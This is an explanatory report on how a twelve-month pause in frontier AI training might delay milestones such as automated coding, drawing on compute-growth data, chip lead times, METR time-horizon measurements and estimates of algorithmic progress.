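# How a twelve-month pause in frontier AI training would change the timing of transformative AI

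## What a training pause stops and how its delay is measured

A training pause is a rule that stops some or all training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for a stated period. Training produces a model such as GPT-5 or Claude by using thousands of specialised chips to process data for weeks or months, adjusting the model along the way. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as the best existing ones and is usually among the largest uses of computing power of its day. People who worry about the speed of AI development have long proposed pausing these runs to give safety researchers and regulators time to prepare. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for a deliberate slowdown, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project,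 a nonprofit forecasting group.

A training pause may delay highly capable AI by less time than the pause lasts. A twelve-month pause might delay it by the full twelve months, or by only a month or two if researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime and companies had a year's worth of new chips ready to use when the pause ended.

### Three uses of the same chips

An AI company divides its computing power, or compute, among three activities. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiments include trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas, generation of artificial training data, and training of models that are never released. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or within the company. Mostly the same chips can do all three, so a rule against one use frees chips for the others.

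Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three AI companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments. Even so, a rule that stopped only final runs would leave most of the R&D compute budget unaffected.

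R&D compute includes some inference. When a company uses a finished model to write research code, that inference is part of its research, and a pause that ignored it would miss a growing part of the work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count such internal use as R&D wherever it helps make models more capable. They give the example of a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19% for serving customers. The 19% isn't wholly separate from R&D, because the company trains later models on some of what its customers' sessions produce.

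### Better methods count as extra compute

Besides gains from chips, AI improves through algorithmic progress, in which researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. This progress is usually stated as a factor per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the factor at about 3.5, so a result that took 350 units of compute one year takes about 100 the next.

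Effective compute combines the two. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or A × C, where C is the compute and A the efficiency of the methods relative to some starting date. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units. A year later its methods are 3.5 times as efficient, so the same 100 units do the work of 350. If the company has also doubled the size of its run, to 200 units, its effective compute is 700, seven times what it was. (The doubling is a round number for the example; actual growth has its own section.)

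A rule that held the run at 100 units for that year would still have let effective compute rise from 100 to 350 if methods had kept improving at the same rate. But a rule aimed at C may also slow A, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and the benefits of some methods may only appear in large runs.

### Stand-ins for "transformative" AI

Writers on the subject usually call AI transformative if it would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A change of that kind is hard to date, as nobody could name the month the industrial revolution began, and measuring a delay in months requires an event that happens at a recognisable time. Quantitative studies therefore use narrower milestones.

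The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first, Automated Coder, is AI that fully automates software engineering. The group's practical criterion is whether a company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The second, Top-expert-dominating AI, beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff period is the time between the two. It matters for a pause because AI would be doing much of the research by then. In one illustration, the group assumes that takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed. Neither milestone has a ready-made test, so people could disagree about whether they had been reached, especially the second.

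Whitfill and colleagues instead use a numerical milestone, AI that can complete software tasks that take a person a month. By convention, a month means four 40-hour weeks, or 160 hours of work, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which calls it the time horizon.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete a set of self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each, and a program scores the results. Agents nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few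 seconds and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's record. In its usual form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the chance that the agent succeeds, and b the steepness of the fall. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

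A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they manage. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on how long a newcomer to the job, such as a freelance contractor, would take, which is longer than someone who already knew the project would need.

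The time-horizon measure is weakest on long tasks, where the interesting milestones lie. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the measure, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 without any change in the model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, and by November 2026 models were well past that limit. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

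Going from a 40-hour week to a 160-hour month takes two doublings, so at that pace the one-month milestone is about seven months away, in the middle of 2027. A twelve-month pause that began now would still be in force on the expected date. Whitfill and colleagues' extrapolation of the older trend gave 2029, which is a reason to treat any calendar year in the 2025 literature as out of date, even where its reasoning about delays still holds.

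The delay is the difference between two dates, one with the pause and one without. An error that stretches every time horizon by the same factor moves both dates together, so it matters less for the delay than for the dates themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible mistakes in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the scale is close to regular above half an hour. It is uneven at the short end, where going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

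Errors in the growth rate don't cancel, though, and the evidence on that rate is less reassuring. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and the same models do worse on work that needs judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October 2026. If these findings hold up, a one-month horizon on METR's suite and AI that can do a month of a researcher's actual work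 are separate milestones that could be years apart, and a pause might delay them by different amounts.

### Four designs of pause

"Pause" is a vague term until someone specifies what has to stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a similar complaint about "pacing", the currently popular word for a controlled slowdown, saying that no one knows what it would mean in practice. Four designs cover most of the pauses whose effects the quantitative studies can help estimate.

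The mildest pause is **a cap on the compute used in any single training run**. Experiments, inference, revenue, hiring and chip purchases all continue. Frontier training may continue too, since a company with better methods can beat its last model without a bigger run. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind Denain and Wu's analysis, has pointed out that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A cap at the size of GPT-4.5's run would therefore not have stopped GPT-5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

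**A freeze on growth in all R&D compute** is broader. Each company keeps the R&D compute it had when the rule began and can use new chips only to serve customers. Researchers can still train models and run as many experiments as before, but not more. How much this slows them depends on what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress comes from experimental compute and that ideas get harder to find, so a steady rate of improvement requires ever more experiments. Under a freeze, algorithmic progress would then continue but gradually slow. If progress depends instead on researchers' own thinking, or on the labour of AI systems that get better at research, a freeze would slow it less.

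Under **a large cut in R&D compute**, companies give up most of the R&D compute they already use. In the AI Futures Project's version, at least 70% of a company's compute serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research with public code and results. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research also produces some techniques that improve capabilities, which the group counts as worth another 5%. Capabilities research therefore continues at a low level, with a full staff who have plenty of time to choose experiments carefully. Larsen and Dean's more recent version would cap capabilities R&D at 15%.

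**A full stop** limits companies to running inference for outside customers, and any chips not needed for that stand idle. Companies can't do frontier training or run experiments. The AI Futures Project notes that people would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and that companies might generate large amounts of training data before the deadline to use afterwards. Customers' sessions would also produce data that companies could later train on, and the group proposes that companies agree not to do so. Researchers could still think and plan what to try first when they can use the chips again.

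Chip factories stay open in all four designs, so the stock of chips grows throughout. The designs differ in where the new chips go and how quickly a company could switch them back to training. All four also assume that the rule covers everyone who matters. If it binds only American companies, their rivals abroad will continue as before, which affects how long a government could maintain the pause.

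Other kinds of slowdown let training continue. A deployment lag, which elifland and romeo (2026) discuss in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, lets companies train new models but forbids them to use a model for AI research until it is a certain number of months old. A ban on releasing models but not on training them would hardly be a training pause, because companies could keep learning how to build more powerful systems, as *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research project AI Impacts, notes.

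### Milestone delay and the two hypotheses

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes pacing as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability appears. Milestone delay is how many months later a given capability arrives than it would have without the pause. A pause can delay near and distant milestones by different amounts. Whitfill and colleagues found such differences even for a gradual slowdown in compute, with longer delays for longer tasks and higher reliability requirements.

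Without a pause, the company with 100 units of compute increases its effective compute sevenfold a year and in two years reaches a milestone that needs 4,900 units. A twelve-month cap holds its training runs at 100 units of compute while its methods improve as fast as before, so when the cap ends its effective compute is 350 units instead of 700. At sevenfold growth a year, effective compute doubles in about four months (ln 2 / ln 7 of a year), so the milestone arrives about four months late if growth resumes at the old rate.

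The delay would be quite different under other assumptions. If the cap also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that methods improved by a factor of 1.9 over the year rather than 3.5, the delay would be about eight months. If the rule stopped all research, the delay would be the full twelve months. If the company had bought chips all year and could double the size of its training run on the first day after the pause, the original case would have no delay.

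The delay depends on two unknowns, how far behind the pause leaves a company and how quickly the company catches up. AI Impacts considers two deliberately simple hypotheses. In the first, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a pause of t months delays it by t months. In the second, progress follows an underlying curve that depends on things the pause doesn't affect, such as the supply of chips and the general state of knowledge. Laboratories return to that curve once they may train again, and the delay shrinks towards zero.

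How much a twelve-month pause delays progress depends on whether a laboratory can skip steps. AI Impacts asks how well a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations would go if the laboratory had not done a run a tenth that size the year before. If it would go nearly as well, the pause causes little delay. If each run teaches things that nobody could have learned otherwise, the pause delays progress by most of a year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where".

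## Data on compute growth and the paths it could take after a pause

How quickly a company catches up after a pause depends partly on how many chips it has by then. It would keep adding chips during the pause while its training runs stopped growing. Even without a pause, a company's chip stock and the size of its training runs grow at different rates.

### Growth in runs, chips and spending

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. Most of Epoch AI's other measures of compute have grown more slowly.

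| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5 | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 | up to 2026 |
| Computing power of OpenAI's chips | 4 | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world | 3 | 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 | since August 2024 |
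| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 | since 2023 |

The figure for OpenAI's chips comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI reported that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Computing power roughly quadrupled each year while electrical capacity tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

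In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of chips was growing much more slowly, about 2.2 times a year, so training runs seemed to be growing more than twice as fast as the stock. Much of the gap between 2.2 and 4 arises because the 2.2 measured growth in compute spending, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, so computing power grew about 3.3 times. Spending has also grown faster since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic's spending went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold a year is therefore a better estimate than 2.2 for growth in a leading company's stock.

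Training runs have still grown a little faster than chip stocks. Companies can give their largest run a bigger share of their chips, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought this could keep run size on trend for another year or two. Companies have also lengthened runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI calculated that if every past frontier run had lasted exactly a year, training compute would have grown 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8.

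Runs can't keep getting longer. A long run ties a company to the chips and methods it started with, and beyond a certain length the company would do better to wait and start with improved ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A company that wanted to make up for a pause by training for longer would then have little room to do so. (If the pause also slowed the improvement of methods, waiting would gain less and the limit would rise somewhat.)

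The fivefold growth figure for training runs is less certain than its long history suggests. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run for which it lists a size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the newest runs may well be below the trend.

### Lead times

Companies have to arrange large amounts of compute years before they use it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how this lead time grows with the size of the investment.

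| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
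| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A chipmaker that wants to expand a factory waits 12 to 18 months for the equipment, most of which comes from the Dutch company ASML, and then has to install it and get it working reliably. A new factory takes about two and a half years to build in the United States, not counting permits.

Epoch AI summarizes the table as showing that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expected longer lead times to slow growth, because investors would want to see what one increase earned before paying for the next. A company growing 2.2 times a year would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

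Investors have been willing to commit money before revenue grows. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, and lenders agreed to much of the financing in early 2026, before its revenue took off. Some construction has also gone faster than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

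Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or permits, so these figures exclude the time a company spends finding a site and securing a power connection.

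### What a pause would do to chip orders

Nearly all the large data centres that will open in the next twelve months are already under construction, so a pause that began now would come too late to affect them. Contracts also make it expensive to refuse the chips. Anthropic has given the most detail about such contracts, in its IPO filing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company owes $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, mostly for computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though only as they deliver it.

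Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, so $70.7 billion would be an increase of about 75%. Allowing for cheaper computing power, the company has already contracted for roughly 2.6 times as much compute as it was buying. This figure is rough because the two dollar amounts may not cover exactly the same costs. But it suggests that Anthropic would receive most of a normal year's compute growth during a pause even if it signed no new contracts. Chip deliveries are also very large by the standards of a year ago. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

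Later orders are less secure because they depend on revenue that could fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a pause stopped new models, they would have less reason to increase their spending, and some might switch to cheaper open models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that many customers are already switching. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, so it has little profit to cover a drop in revenue.

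A full stop would also push prices down. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. If it moved all of its research chips to serving customers, it would have about five times as much capacity to sell, and its competitors would be doing the same. Lower prices might attract enough extra use to offset some of the lost income. A cap on the size of training runs would probably hurt revenue much less, since companies could keep releasing better models.

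Investors' confidence matters because companies pay for much of their capacity with borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and are due to release about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. A pause wouldn't interrupt this funding as long as Anthropic kept up its payments.

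The next deal would probably cost more. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part it doesn't back, which is repaid last. They have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with any change in regulation, let alone one as large as a pause. The big cloud companies are also exposed. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front.

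Investors may already be reacting to much smaller disappointments. Shares in CoreWeave and other companies that borrow to rent out chips have been falling, which Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, links to slower revenue growth at Anthropic and to rising interest rates. This is one commentator's reading. No government has stopped frontier training for a year, so the size of any cut in chip orders is a guess. The timing is easier to predict. The effects of fewer chip orders would show up after about half a year and those of fewer new data centres after about two years, so most of the impact would come after the pause had ended.

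### Three paths after a pause

On a shifted path, compute growth resumes at the old rate from the level where it was frozen. On a recovering path, compute returns to where it would have been without the pause. On a lowered path, growth resumes at a slower rate than before.

Suppose a company's largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, like Grok 4's, and its chip stock is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, like OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Today's figures are probably several times higher, but the ratios would be the same. Without a pause, run size grows fivefold a year and the chip stock fourfold. A twelve-month pause caps run size at its starting level while chips continue to arrive. On the lowered path, chip orders weaken, so in the second year the stock only doubles and run size grows 2.5 times. These two second-year figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

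| Path | Run size at start | Month 12 | Month 24 | Stock at start | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 | 25 | 125 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 27.2 |
| Shifted | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 27.2 |
| Recovering | 5 | 5 | 125 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 27.2 |
| Lowered | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.6 |

*Run size in units of 10^26 operations; stock in millions of H100-equivalents.*

At month 24, the shifted path is twelve months behind in run size and stays there. The recovering path has caught up. The lowered path is about 17 months behind and falls roughly five months further behind for every year that the slower growth lasts. The delay in capability would be shorter if methods improved during the pause.

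To recover, the company has to increase its run size 25-fold in a year, which the number of chips makes plausible. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 30% of that. At that rate, the 6.8 million H100-equivalents at month 12 could complete a run of 25 × 10^26 operations, the size the company would have reached without a pause, in about two weeks. The largest data centre operating today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete it alone in a little over two months. Computing power that builds up unused for training during a pause, and allows a jump in training scale afterwards, is called a compute overhang.

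The company would still have to take those chips from customers and experiments, and its researchers might not know how to make such a large run work without practising on intermediate ones. If everyone believed the pause would end on time, orders would probably stay close to plan and run size would fall between the shifted and recovering paths. The lowered path would become more likely if investors expected the government to extend the pause or impose another.

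### Limits on construction

Restrictions on data centres slow compute growth in a different way. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures restrict construction in various ways, according to a CNBC count quoted by Political Wire (2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

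Statewide limits would matter more than local ones, since a developer blocked in one town can try another. Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, had called on the outgoing governor to halt data-centre projects until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Opposition has also reached the sites of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. Epoch AI mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site.

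Data centres take about two years to build, so a project that voters blocked in November 2026 would mostly have added capacity from late 2028. The restrictions would therefore have little effect on compute in 2027, when a training pause that began now would have its whole effect on run size. They also leave no overhang, because data centres that were never built can't be switched back to training when a rule expires. Only large losses would matter much. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, losing a tenth of it sets growth back by about five weeks, and losing half sets it back by between seven and eight months.

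### Slower growth without a pause

Compute growth will probably slow in the next few years whatever governments do. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had about 15–20% of the operational total at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, unless spending on chips and data centres, which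 may reach $1 trillion in 2027, more than doubled every year. Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's own spending forecasts into compute and also found a slowdown, with growth staying near its past rate until about 2028.

If a pause shifts the whole compute growth curve back by a year, it delays training runs of a given size by twelve months at any growth rate. The delay from a permanent loss of chips depends on how fast compute is growing. If cancelled orders leave a company with half the compute it would otherwise have had, it is about five months behind when compute grows fivefold a year and about nine months behind when it grows 2.5-fold. If growth is slower in the 2030s, a shortfall caused by weaker investment after a pause would therefore lead to a longer delay then than the same shortfall would today.

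## Experiments on how far AI improves with training compute held fixed

Under a cap on run size, effective compute would grow only as fast as methods improve. Published estimates of that rate range from a factor of about 1.5 per year to a factor of 60. They differ partly because they measure different things. Most cover years when training runs were growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on that growth.

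### Estimates from released models

Most estimates come from comparing models that companies have already released. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and estimated the growth rates from hundreds of past models. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval for this yearly reduction was 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

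The approach assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Ho (2026) calls this assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the companies with the largest runs also have the best methods, the fit can attribute progress to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Later estimates have mostly been higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimates a factor of about 6 a year with its main method and 20 with a simpler regression. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. Comparisons like this can be badly wrong when data are scarce. For example, GPT-5, released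 a month after Grok 4, roughly matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, which annualises to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

These high figures also measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and matching a model is easier than beating it. A company can match a large model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Under a compute cap, a frontier company would need to get more capability from the same compute, and too few models have known training compute to measure that rate of improvement well.

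Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce past gains by experiment. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate results would have given a factor of 21.7.

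The methods Gundlach and colleagues tested, plus generous allowances for those they hadn't, gave less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 estimate of a threefold gain per year implies about 22,000-fold. To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. By Ho's reading of the results, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times.

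They found one other gain that grew with scale. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data, and correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two gains that depended on scale accounted for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

A company held at 5 × 10^26 operations would keep the full advantage that the Transformer gives at that size, but it could not increase that advantage by using more compute. Further gains would depend on how often someone invents something new that helps at the capped size. Dividing the Transformer's 352-fold gain out of the total leaves less than tenfold for the remaining methods at the 2023 scale. Spread over the six years after 2017, that is at most 1.5 times a year. A twelve-month pause could easily fall between big inventions, or it could include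 one.

That calculation leaves out better training data, which may matter more than better models. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public data sets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute would, and newer model recipes as much as 3.7 times. Changing both together was worth about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, much less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

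Companies can keep improving data under a size cap, since much of the work is filtering text and checking the effect on small models. But most of the data sets in this experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only up to a limit. Patel and Han didn't test artificial data or data that experts write for training, which companies now use heavily.

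### A race on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, of about 124 million parameters, to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

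This looks much faster than the other estimates, but contestants spent the first eight months mostly applying already published methods. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, a 3.0-fold speedup to adapted ones and only a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas that began in the contest. The record reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and then hardly moved until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. From January 2025 to May 2026, the speedup averaged about 1.8 times a year.

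*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compared the contest with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. It found that compute efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.2 including gains from better data. The 2.2 figure is less certain because OpenAI never said exactly how it trained GPT-2.

Some of the ideas work on much larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the speedrun, and Chinese companies later used it to train the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Others help only at one model size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some probably won't scale. Contestants also tune for shorter and shorter training runs, because they are trying to reach a fixed performance target with less compute. Frontier companies under a cap would instead be trying to improve performance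 with a fixed amount of compute.

### Gains after pre-training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then makes it better at particular kinds of work. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute.

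Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI could use a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it did more post-training on a smaller model. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models are an obvious explanation, although the first ones came out some months after April.

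How much of this could continue depends on whether the cap covers post-training as well as pre-training. Companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, from a small base. If the cap covers both stages together, they can continue only until their combined compute reaches it. If it covers only pre-training, they can use as much compute as they like for reinforcement learning, and the cap would be much weaker.

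Companies could also spend more on inference, letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for how inference trades off against capability. By those figures, tripling inference is worth about as much as multiplying training compute by 1.8 to 3.1.

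Multiplying that by the other gains would count some progress twice, because much of the fall in price comes from better-trained small models, which are cheaper to run. The trade-off also comes from a 2023 study that predates reasoning models, and it can't hold without limit, since models fail at some problems however long they work on them.

### Can researchers learn enough from small runs?

The estimates so far assume that researchers would keep finding new methods at the old rate. People disagree about whether they would. Some think good ideas are the scarce input and that researchers can test most ideas with little compute, while others think the scarce input is compute for experiments, especially large ones.

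The speedrun favours experiments that need little compute. For *Expenditure horizon* (2026), METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a full run takes less than two minutes, so compute was unlikely to be the bottleneck. METR notes that testing whether a change to pre-training works on a frontier model can take millions of dollars of training compute.

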